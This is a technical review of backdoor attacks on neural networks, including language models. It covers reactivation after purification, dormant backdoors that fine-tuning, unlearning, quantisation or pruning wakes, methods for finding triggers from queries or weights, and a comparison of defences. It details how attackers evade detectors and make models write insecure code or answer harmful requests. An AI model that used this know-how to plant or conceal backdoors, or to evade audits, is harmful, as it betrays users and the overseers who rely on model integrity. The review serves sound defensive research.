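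Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the coefficient tends to rise with the success of their weight-reading attack. They calculated a separate correlation for each backdoor, across the different defences, and reported a strong one "in most cases". With six defences, each correlation would be based on six points and would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

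Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that the remnant causes the vulnerability. The team suggests that SAU, SAM and BAU have low coefficients because their training resembles adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered pictures correctly. Such training could lower the coefficient and, separately, make the network harder to fool. The coefficient and the vulnerability would then be correlated even if the remnant played no part in the attack.

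### Along the line between two networks

The second internal measure uses weights instead of activity. It mixes the weights of two networks, a method from research on linear mode connectivity that Min and colleagues used to explain why retuning works so quickly. If the error stays low at every mixture, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. For triggered pictures, Min and colleagues defined the error as 1 − ASR, so a working backdoor counts as low error.

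This error rises steeply along the line from the backdoored network to a purified one, and the team takes this to mean that the two lie in different basins. There is almost no barrier between them on ordinary images. ASR stays low all along the line between an ordinarily purified network and the exactly purified one, so these two seem to share a basin.

With exact purification, the attack success rate (ASR) returns later than with other defenses as the purified network moves back toward the backdoored one. It was still at most 2% at an equal mixture of the two.

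However, the mixing proportion *t*, which runs from 0 for the backdoored network to 1 for the purified one, is only a fraction of the distance between them, and that distance can differ between defences. Suppose one purified network is 10 units from the backdoored one and its ASR returns at *t* = 0.5, while another is 25 units away and its ASR returns at *t* = 0.2. In both cases the backdoor comes back 5 units from the backdoored weights. The second network is safer because it moved further, although the backdoor's region is equally wide in both directions. Plotting ASR against distance as well would show whether a network is safer because it moved further or because the backdoor's region is narrower in that direction.

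A clean network can't easily serve as the reference here, because separately trained networks often have a high error on the line between them for reasons unrelated to any backdoor, such as having the same features in a different order. That leaves exact purification, which includes special training against the trigger, as the reference. Retuning also doesn't have to follow the straight line, so a network could look safe along it and still have a short route back to a working backdoor in another direction.

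Both measures are mainly useful in research, because they require the backdoored network and images containing the trigger. The coefficient also requires a clean network of the same design. An owner who suspects a downloaded model probably still has the original file but is unlikely to have the trigger. If they had a clean network, they would have little use for the suspect one.

### Changing the remnant directly

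To show that a remnant causes reactivation, an experimenter has to change the remnant and see whether the result changes too. Min and colleagues partly do this with a defence that pushes weights further along the line and makes retuning less effective. Fu and Gao test this in more detail with their language-model adapter.

In the six-round experiment, the attack success rate after the first pass fell step by step as the remnant shrank. But the adapter's total change to the model also shrank with each round, which might explain the drop instead.

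They tested this by altering size and direction separately. In two versions of the poisoned adapter, they added random noise until the total change was more than twice as large, and ASR after one pass was still 100%. In two others, they kept the size of the change but scrambled its directions. ASR after one pass fell to 0%, and the training loss was close to the base model's, even though the scrambled change was larger than the one left in the singly purified adapter. The size of the change alone therefore can't explain the head start, which depends on the directions of the change.

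Scrambling destroys everything the adapter has learned, including its ordinary skills, so scrambling alone can't show that the backdoor, rather than those skills, provides the head start. The trigger's main direction also overlaps heavily with the one the adapter uses for ordinary requests, averaging 0.55 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). But the adapter trained only on harmless examples had a first-pass loss of 3.020, higher than the base model's 2.270. Its ordinary skills made the malicious behaviour harder to learn, which rules out the simplest alternative, that such skills provide the head start.

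Together, these controls are good evidence that a remnant of the backdoor speeds up relearning in this adapter. But most of them come from one model with half a billion parameters and a 12-prompt benchmark, and they concern further training. The image papers report no comparable experiment for altered inputs. Such an experiment would gradually remove the remnant, keep the network's general resistance to adversarial examples unchanged, and check whether the attack stops working.

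## What if the model's owner wakes the backdoor by accident?

Retuning and altered inputs both require the attacker to act on the purified model. An attacker can also release a model whose backdoor starts working only when the owner changes the weights for an ordinary reason, such as adapting the model to a new task or shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware. Because the owner makes that change, the attacker needs no write access after the release.

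In this case, the attacker built the backdoor to be dormant from the start, so an ordinary test before the owner changes the model finds nothing, even with the right trigger. A purified backdoor, by contrast, worked before purification, so anyone who had the trigger then could have detected it.

In some of these attacks, the attacker still has to put a patch or keyword in the input after the owner changes the model. In others, the owner's change is itself the trigger and the model then misbehaves for everyone, so these are backdoors only in a loose sense. For this second kind, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of relevant test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants.

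### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, but Li, Wang and colleagues built one that fine-tuning switches on (*Dormant Backdoor*, AAAI 2026). They planted it in CLIP, with a nearly invisible pattern as the trigger. Then, as an owner might, they fine-tuned CLIP with a LoRA adapter to classify images from one of five datasets, such as pet breeds or dishes of food. The attack success rate (ASR) was below 1% in every test before fine-tuning and above 99% in every test afterwards. On a dataset of everyday objects, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor from 91.2% to 4.5%.

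Li, Wang and colleagues criticise two earlier attacks of this type, Latent Backdoor (2019) and Hibernated Backdoor (2022), for assuming that the attacker has the owner's training data or something very similar. Owners usually keep their data private, and someone who uploads a model may not know what task it will be used for. In the researchers' main test, the attacker prepares with ImageNet, a public image collection, and sees none of the owner's images.

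The criticism is fair, but their own attacker may know more than the paper suggests. The experiments use the first class of each dataset as the target, so the attacker seems to need to know at least one of the owner's labels. When the team varied the fine-tuning method, optimiser and learning rate, ASR never fell below 94%. But the default figures in that comparison match those from an easier test, in which the attacker prepared with other classes from the owner's dataset. The results also include no ASR for a clean CLIP fine-tuned the same way.

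Li, Wang and colleagues describe their attack as the first of its kind to need no knowledge of the owner's task. However, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, had already shown something similar for language models. Their attacker knows neither the owner's data nor the settings. They prepared models of up to three billion parameters and fine-tuned them on harmless public datasets:

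| Behaviour and model | Before | After general instructions | After code | After maths | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising when a keyword is present, 1B | 0.1% | – | 68.1% | 40.1% | 49.2% |
| Answering harmful requests, 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Answering harmful requests, 3B, never attacked | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

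The last row is the control, a model that was never attacked. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its safeguards too, so the attack accounts for only about 45 to 70 points of the final rates.

The attack's success depended more on the owner's choices than the paper's phrase "remarkably robust" suggests. In the advertising test, ASR stayed below 5% at three of the four learning rates and below 9% when the owner trained a LoRA adapter. These low rates matter less to an attacker who uploads a model for thousands of people to download, because the attack needs to work for only some of them.

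Zhang's reinforcement learning experiments are a similar case, because there too the owner trained on unaltered data.

### Deleting training data

People sometimes have a legal right to have their data deleted, but a model trained on that data may still reflect it. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model without retraining all of it.

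*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone who never changes the weights directly can turn this into an attack. The attacker contributes two sets of correctly labelled images to the training data, one that teaches the backdoor and one that masks it. Later, they submit a valid request for the owner to delete some of the masking images, and the deletion wakes the backdoor. The attacker can therefore choose when this happens instead of waiting for the owner to fine-tune the model.

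The team tested three unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, deleting half a percent of the training images:

| Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| PUMA | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| First-Order | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

SISA divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models that used the deleted examples. The deletion works correctly because retraining uses only the remaining data. But those data are poisoned, so more accurate unlearning wouldn't prevent the attack.

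PUMA and First-Order adjust the existing weights instead, and clean accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points. An owner would notice the drop but might not suspect an attack, because deleting the same number of clean images reduces accuracy by a similar amount.

The backdoor has some effect even beforehand. The backdoored model gives the attacker's label to 9% to 14% of these images, while a clean classifier would probably do so for about 1%. But only someone with the trigger could measure this difference.

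The attacker prepares the attack on substitute models and must guess the owner's architecture and unlearning method. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack usually still worked when either guess was wrong. They also argue that earlier attacks assumed too much. Some needed false labels, which an inspection might catch, and one relied on deleting images the attacker never supplied, a request a careful provider would refuse.

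### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that a large model fits on a smaller machine. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantised model, and an attacker can publish one that behaves well until it is quantised.

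*ReQOR* (2026), a defence paper, calls this a quantisation-conditioned backdoor and notes that it needs no trigger in the input. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), research on these attacks has spread from image classifiers to language models. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), a language model produced secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, but less than 3% of the time after 8-bit quantisation.

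The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the owner will do, but has to prepare for the kinds of quantisation the owner is likely to use. The early attacks worked only on simple rounding. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended them to GGUF, a more complex family of formats popular for running models on personal computers. A well-meaning third party often converts the model to GGUF and shares the result, so the person who runs it may never have handled the original.

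The team prepared one version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to attack nine GGUF formats at once. At full precision, the attacked model's code always passed an automated security check, while the original model's code passed 71.5% of the time. Someone who tested both models at full precision would therefore have had a reason to prefer the attacked one. After quantisation, its code passed only 11% to 44% of the time, depending on the format. In a separate test, the share of replies with advertising rose from 0.9% to between 24% and 86%.

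The quantisation format still matters. When the team tried the same method on a smaller model with two other kinds of quantisation, the advertising rate barely exceeded 1%. On the simpler formats, *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 86% for needless refusals, 92% for advertising and 98% for answering harmful requests.

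In all of these attacks, the owner downloads the whole model from the attacker. Using a trusted base model and downloading only a LoRA adapter isn't enough to protect the owner, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in November in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. Their attacker controls only the adapter and doesn't know the owner's quantisation settings. They tested adapters that moderate content, judge the mood of financial news, and choose which software function to call. After quantisation, the moderation adapter labelled one category of unsafe request as safe.

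| How the owner runs the base model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 0–7.3% |
| Five quantisation methods the attacker prepared for | 47.7–100% |
| Other settings of three of those methods | 24.7–99.7% |
| Other 4-bit software | 40.3–77.8% |
| Other 8-bit software | 12.1–15.7% |

The 7.3% comes from the moderation task, where a benign adapter made the same mistake just as often. Eight-bit quantisation looks much safer here, but the 2024 result shows that an attacker can target it too.

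### Pruning

Some owners prune a model, setting its least important weights to zero, to save memory rather than to remove a backdoor. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built language models that misbehave only after this kind of pruning. The attacker knows the three pruning methods offered by vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, but not which method the owner will choose, how many weights it will remove, or what sample text it will use to judge their importance.

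An attacked Qwen2.5-7B model answered 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning and between 51% and 96% afterwards, depending on the pruning settings. The original model's rate rose from 7.7% to between 8% and 29%, so pruning alone explains only a small part of the rise. Other results were less consistent, with the attack success rate after pruning ranging from 4.7% to 98.8% in a Llama model prepared for advertising.

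The paper also tests some defences. Using refusals of harmful requests as the sample text cut ASR to below 4% for one pruning method, SparseGPT, but had little effect on another, Wanda. With SparseGPT, it also lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by three to four points. Fine-tuning the pruned model on refusals brought ASR close to zero within five steps, but an owner who knows to do this has probably already found the problem.

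### When should an owner test?

An owner should test the exact model and settings that will be deployed, and test again after any change. Even the order of steps can matter. When Li, Zhu and colleagues merged their adapter into the base model before quantising, instead of quantising the base model alone, ASR ranged from 1.6% to 98.4% across the tests. A test result for an adapter is therefore of little use without details of the rest of the setup. For the same reason, a model-sharing site that scans only full-precision files can't rule out backdoors in quantised copies.

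Li, Zhu and colleagues propose an audit that compares the same model before and after quantisation. The owner collects test examples with known correct answers, sorts them into groups, and calculates for each group *c*

*H*_c = (number of examples with an acceptable decision before and an unacceptable one after) / (number of examples in the group)

The owner rejects the model if *H*_c exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group.

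Grouping the test examples matters because an attack can affect only a few kinds of input. Suppose a moderation test has 1,000 requests, 50 of them about illegal drugs, and after quantisation the model wrongly passes 40 of those 50. Overall accuracy falls by four points, which an owner might attribute to rounding, but *H*_c for the drug group is 80%. The audit can still miss an attack if the test set has few examples of what the attacker targets.

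The controls for fine-tuning and pruning show that some deterioration is normal, so an owner who has an unattacked model of the same kind should make the same change to it and compare the two.

Purification also changes the weights, so an owner who fine-tunes a suspicious download on clean data as a precaution may wake the backdoor, as the attacker intended. It is unclear how often this would happen, because Li, Wang and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning for a new task, not dedicated purification methods such as FST. Even if the ASR is low before purification, it is still worth measuring afterwards.

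An owner can sometimes catch the behaviour before fine-tuning is finished, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that it appears within a few hundred steps. Changing a copy of the model in some other way can also reveal it. Four-bit quantisation raised the advertising rate of one of their models from 0.3% to 91.8%, and adding random noise to the weights raised it to 99.1%. With a quarter as much noise, the rate was only 0.6%.

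Noise had the opposite effect on the GGUF attack. In *Mind the Gap*, adding a suitable amount of noise to the attacked models before quantisation made the code they generated about as secure as the original model's. A noisy copy that behaves well is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to quantise without noise.

Testing a model after changing it works best when the change alone activates the backdoor, because the model then misbehaves on ordinary prompts. Testing is much less reliable when the attack also needs a secret trigger. Even after fine-tuning, the language model with the keyword backdoor advertised in at most 0.4% of its replies when the keyword was absent. The fine-tuned CLIP models in the *Dormant Backdoor* experiments classified ordinary images about as accurately as clean models did.

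In these models, the owner's change makes an inactive backdoor work like an ordinary one, and the owner still doesn't know the trigger. But there is now a working trigger for search methods to look for. Li, Wang and colleagues report that their model passed seven backdoor detectors, which they attribute to the backdoor being inactive before fine-tuning. They don't report how the same detectors did on the fine-tuned model, which is the one an owner would deploy.

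## Can someone who does not know the trigger find it?

The published reactivation attacks all start from the trigger or from triggered examples. A stranger who wants to exploit someone else's backdoor and an auditor checking a model for one both lack these. Without the trigger, the auditor can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), run the retuning test or carry out exact purification.

A stranger who wants to use the backdoor needs to find an input that activates it, but an auditor can reject the model after learning what the backdoor does, even without learning what triggers it.

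Someone who does not know the trigger may not need to find the exact one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also caused backdoored language models to give harmful replies. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, therefore count a search as successful if it finds any trigger whose attack success rate (ASR) reaches a chosen threshold.

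### Searching with queries alone

Someone who only reads a model's replies will see the backdoor only if one of their inputs happens to set it off. If a share *ρ* of all candidate triggers works, the chance that *L* random guesses all miss is

(1 − *ρ*)^*L*

Suppose only one of the 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases in Khilar's example works. A searcher would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ guesses for an even chance of finding it, which would take 130,000 years at a million guesses per second. But if one candidate in a thousand works, 3,000 guesses give a 95% chance. The difficulty depends heavily on how many other inputs set off the backdoor, which the searcher doesn't know in advance.

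A searcher can do better than random guessing if failed attempts also give them information. Hwang and Seok calculated the minimum number of queries needed when the searcher sees only labels. They designed two families of image classifiers whose members each have exactly one working trigger. With 48 possible classifiers, the best strategy needs at most 5 queries in one family and 15 in the other. If the searcher learns only whether each answer was the target label, it needs up to 47 queries in either family.

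The gap arises because a single wrong label can rule out half of the main group of classifiers in the easier family, but may rule out only one in the harder family. Experiments on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 confirmed the numbers.

However, these searchers know far more than a stranger would. They know the target label, have a list that includes the working trigger, and know how each of the 48 classifiers would respond to every query. The result shows that one backdoor can be much harder to find than another with the same ASR, but it doesn't show that a stranger could find either. Hwang and Seok also list earlier methods for inspecting classifiers through their outputs, including B3D, which needs the probability of each label, and AEVA, which uses only the final label.

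For language models, the closest thing to a query-only search is an experiment that Hughes, Xing and colleagues published on the forum LessWrong in 2026. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. The team added one token or suspected trigger at a time to such requests, using 12,000 random tokens and a list of suspected triggers, and measured how often the model complied. This scan doesn't use the weights, although the team had them.

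In most of the models, the planted single-token trigger had a high attack success rate, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. Someone who doesn't know the trigger and only wants harmful answers could use any token that works. An auditor would find the result harder to interpret, because a model that gives harmful answers when prompted with many random words may simply have weak safeguards.

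The strings tested included the planted trigger, so the scan shows whether the trigger would stand out when tested, but not whether someone who didn't know it would find it. It is also feasible to test every one-token trigger, but not every four-token phrase.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

An auditor who has the weights of both the suspect model and its base model can subtract one set from the other. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model.

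The idea is that a model trained to watch for a certain token must have changed how its early layers respond to that token. Let Δ*W* be the change that fine-tuning made to one weight matrix, and *x*ₖ the vector that this matrix normally receives when the model reads token *k*. Khilar measures *x*ₖ on the trusted base model. The raw score for the token is

*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W*·*x*ₖ‖ over the matrices that read a layer's input

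Each token gets separate scores for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. A high score means that fine-tuning strongly changed how that part handles the token. But raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

The auditor therefore makes several clean fine-tunes of the base model, scores the differences between pairs of them, and compares:

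*z*(*k*) = [*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)] / *s*(*k*)

Here *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across the clean pairs. The method ranks tokens by their highest *z* in the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top one. Five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model are enough. Ranking by *z*-score found the trigger in all three test cases, while ranking by raw score found it in none.

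Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

That result is striking, but one token isn't the whole trigger. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing the obvious completions. This seems optimistic, since "Quartz" doesn't obviously go with "ledger", and three unknown tokens leave about 10¹⁴ possibilities. Lower-ranked tokens may help, because for some of the triggers Khilar used to develop the method, the top two tokens were both pieces of the trigger.

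The method is much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. It still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the earliest layers untouched. But it failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had put the backdoor in deeper layers and disguised the earlier ones. It also failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to keep the trigger's score low. Those models still had an ASR of 100%, and their clean accuracy hadn't dropped. In each of them, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

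The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, and all learned the same artificial task. Model size may matter a great deal. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters but was only modestly better than chance at 7 billion.

### Reading the effect instead

In another November study, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tries to find out what the backdoor does. In the study's scenario, a team orders a fine-tuned coding model from a supplier and wants to know whether it does anything they didn't ask for. When the prompt contains a trigger phrase, the backdoor makes the model write code that sends web requests to the wrong address. For example, a request meant for an address ending in ".test" goes to one ending in ".invalid".

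A script turns the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights into a one-page summary with two tables. The first lists the tokens that lie along the main directions of the change. The second lists what the model's last feed-forward layer now promotes at each token taken from six example answers. In one telling row, the new weights favour "invalid" where the model would write "test". The language model GPT-6 Astra then reads this page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

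Bulut ran 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, most of them without a backdoor. As a comparison, GPT-6 Astra also read a page listing the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. Bulut found these tokens by running the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks without the trigger.

| Models | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
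| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 backdoored models from the weights and described the change correctly in all of them. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. Its verdicts therefore depended on the rows that showed the redirect. However, a simple script that read the same page did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

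The method failed on the LoRA adapters because they changed only the attention parts of the network, so the table for the last feed-forward layer was empty. Other ways of reading adapters may work, since a detector that Khilar cites worked on smaller models. But people often share customised models as LoRA adapters, so this is a serious gap in the method.

It also did poorly on backdoors it wasn't designed for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a different new ending, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful behaviours that another language model had proposed. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

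Even a false positive rate of 2.2% is a problem for anyone screening many models. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 shared models had this backdoor. At the measured rates, the auditor would flag eight or nine of them, along with about 220 clean ones. That may be acceptable if the auditor then examines each flagged model more closely, but a flag alone isn't enough to call a model backdoored.

The output comparison can reveal a backdoor even when the input doesn't contain the trigger, because training on the backdoor can also make its effect slightly more likely when the trigger is absent. If the probability of "invalid" rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the reply will almost never change, but someone who sees the probabilities can notice the increase. The usual claim that testing finds a backdoor only if the input contains the trigger is true of tests that look only at the model's replies.

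In principle, someone could make this comparison without reading the weights, but they would need detailed token probabilities from both models and example tasks close to what the backdoor affects. A service that returns only text, or probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, might hide the signal. Neither of Bulut's pages shows the trigger, so a stranger who used this method would learn what the backdoor does but not how to activate it.

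### Larger models and general directions

Hughes and colleagues got much less encouraging results, even though their auditor had the weights and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. They first used an optimiser to search for text that would make the model comply with harmful requests. It found plenty, but never the planted trigger. They then tried a version that was also meant to shift the model's "refusal direction", the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. This got more harmful replies but still recovered no triggers.

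A third method, which measures how sharply each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to be the full paper on these experiments, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors".

These results are compatible with Khilar's. Khilar's auditor compares the suspect model with its base model and several clean fine-tunes, while Hughes and colleagues use optimisers to search for inputs to the suspect itself. Khilar also counts finding one token of a longer trigger phrase as a success. Still, Hughes and colleagues worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters and consider their own backdoors unrealistically simple, so real ones may be harder to find.

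Some triggers are defined by meaning rather than exact wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They knew what the backdoor did and could inspect the model's internal activity. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A method that ranks single tokens might also struggle, because many different phrases can express the same condition.

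Someone who does not know the trigger can instead look for a general internal sign of misbehaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters, aiming to switch the backdoors off rather than find the triggers. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs, and took the vector from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents.

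Adding vectors built without the trigger worked no better than adding random ones. No single vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't have the trigger. So even a defender who can read and alter everything inside the model is at a disadvantage without the trigger.

One reason may be that a backdoor can produce a behaviour without using the model's normal mechanism for it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an eight-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. In most of the middle and later layers, tests of the model's internal activity still classified the text as English. A defender looking for signs of French in those layers would have missed the trigger's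 signal. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that knowing the refusal direction didn't help them find backdoors that disable refusal.

### How much do the weights help?

Access to the weights gives an auditor an advantage, but mostly when the auditor also has the base model. Both November methods require the base model and clean fine-tunes for comparison. These requirements aren't always realistic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) assumes that an auditor knows at most which base model the suspect model came from, "and sometimes not even that".

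As Khilar notes, cryptographers have proved that, at least in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor, even one who reads every weight. An auditor who found the trigger could test it and expose the backdoor, so the trigger must be just as hard to find. An attacker who can only poison training data may not be able to hide a backdoor this well, because the network has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples.

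If the weights are public, a stranger can use the same methods as the auditor. Purification may not prevent this. In one of Khilar's models, retraining the early layers on clean data destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. If that happens often, someone who downloads a purified model could learn part of the trigger from it. One model is very little evidence, though, and Khilar didn't test standard purification methods.

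In these experiments, attackers who did not know the trigger and could only send queries achieved much less. None of them recovered the trigger from a purified model. They can still often make an image classifier return a chosen label, but the tests on clean networks showed that this also works without a backdoor.

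## Which defences hold against both kinds of attacker?

No defence in the published tests stopped both retuning and altered inputs for every backdoor. BI-BAU, a method from 2026, came closest on image classifiers, but it made them noticeably less accurate.

The best evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues (2026), who tested the same purified classifiers against both retuning and the Query-based Reactivation Attack. They planted ten backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and gave each defence 5% of the clean training images. The table shows averages over the ten backdoors. Before purification, the networks' clean accuracy averaged 90.3%.

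| Defence | ASR after purification | ASR after retuning | ASR after query attack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% | 4.4 points |
| SAU | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% | 5.9 points |
| PAM | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% | 7.2 points |
| BI-BAU (untargeted) | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% | 6.1 points |
| Exact purification | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% | 3.0 points |

"Untargeted" means the version of BI-BAU for an owner who doesn't know which label the attacker wants.

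Retuning beat the query attack on average against every defence. But the averages include backdoors that purification never silenced. BTI, for example, left the Blended backdoor at 82.6%. The next table therefore covers only the backdoors that each defence had brought below 10%, and shows how far each attack raised them:

| Defence | Backdoors silenced | Average ASR before the attack | Rise from retuning | Rise from query attack |
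|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI | 5 of 10 | 4.1% | 58.5 points | 45.3 points |
| SAU | 7 of 10 | 4.4% | 73.0 points | 35.2 points |
| PAM | 7 of 10 | 3.6% | 41.3 points | 22.1 points |
| BI-BAU (untargeted) | 9 of 10 | 2.7% | 9.1 points | 2.1 points |

The rows cover different sets of backdoors, so small differences between them mean little. Still, whether BTI or SAU does better depends on the attack. SAU also had the lowest ASR of six defences in the 2024 experiments with a score-based query search, yet retuning undid it more thoroughly than it undid any other defence here. An owner who chose SAU because it resists altered inputs would be badly exposed to anyone who can change the weights.

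The query column is limited evidence of resistance to query-only attackers, because preparing this attack involves retuning the purified network. BI-BAU's 5.75% is therefore not an independent second success. The 2024 search, which needs only scores, would be a better check, but the 2026 comparison doesn't include it.

The two attacks sometimes give different results. When the team repeated the comparison on traffic signs, retuning brought the average attack success rate after PAM to 31.9%, while the query attack stayed at almost zero. On the CIFAR-10 network that BI-BAU had purified of SSBA, the query attack did better, reaching 14.8% compared with 7.0% for retuning.

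The papers also use the abbreviation "EP" for two different defences. Min and colleagues use it for exact purification. In the 2026 paper, it refers to a pruning method that left ASR at 51.5% on average before any reactivation attempt, and exact purification is called "IBU". A reader who confused the two would think that exact purification, the idealised benchmark, had failed.

### PAM: moving further from the backdoored weights

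Min and colleagues found that ordinary purification stops too close to the backdoored weights, and they designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to fix this. Fine-tuning stops moving the weights once the network's outputs are correct, because the error and its gradient are then close to zero. PAM keeps the weights moving by measuring the error a short distance back towards the backdoored network, where the backdoor is still partly active.

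Let *W*₀ be the backdoored weights, *W* the current ones and *L* the error on an image *x* with correct label *y*. PAM looks for the weights that minimise the average of

*L*( *f*(*W* + *ρ*·(*W*₀ − *W*)/‖*W*₀ − *W*‖; *x*), *y* )

The fraction is a step of length 1 from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, and *ρ* sets how far PAM moves in that direction. PAM calculates the gradient at that point but applies it to *W*. Training can therefore converge only when a network that is *ρ* closer to the backdoored one also gives the right answers. A larger *ρ* pushes the weights further from the backdoored ones but reduces accuracy more.

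The training images include ordinary images and imitations of triggered ones, all correctly labelled. PAM uses BTI to produce the imitations because the owner doesn't have the trigger.

In the original tests, PAM kept the average ASR after retuning between 3.7% and 5.0% across four CIFAR-10 set-ups with three architectures. With the five ordinary defences, ASR had ended at 84% to 98% on the ResNet-18. PAM lowered that network's clean accuracy by about two points. Results were worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where the average ASR after retuning was 7.5% and accuracy fell by almost five points. However, the paper's text gives an average below 4.5% on all three datasets.

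The 2026 results are much worse, as this comparison by backdoor shows:

| Backdoor | PAM, purified | PAM, retuned | BI-BAU, purified | BI-BAU, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 58.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Blended | 0.4% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 20.3% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Input-Aware | 8.3% | 9.6% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| SSBA | 5.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| Refool | 6.7% | 82.5% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
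| SIG | 4.0% | 69.6% | 0.5% | 33.8% |
| Narcissus | 0.0% | 72.7% | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Adap-Blend | 54.7% | 72.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 28.4% | 45.6% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to entanglement between the weight changes that encode the trigger and those that encode ordinary classification. With a simple backdoor, the two sets of changes are almost at right angles, so a defence can undo the first without disturbing the second. They are harder to separate in the last five backdoors in the table. SIG and Narcissus, for instance, keep the correct labels on their poisoned images, so the network learns the trigger alongside the genuine features of the target category.

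This matters for PAM because BTI builds its imitations by separating out the features that ordinary classification uses. If the backdoor relies on some of the same features, the imitations miss part of it, and PAM never trains against that part. After retuning, the five entangled backdoors averaged 68.6% and the other five 21.8%, which fits this explanation fairly well.

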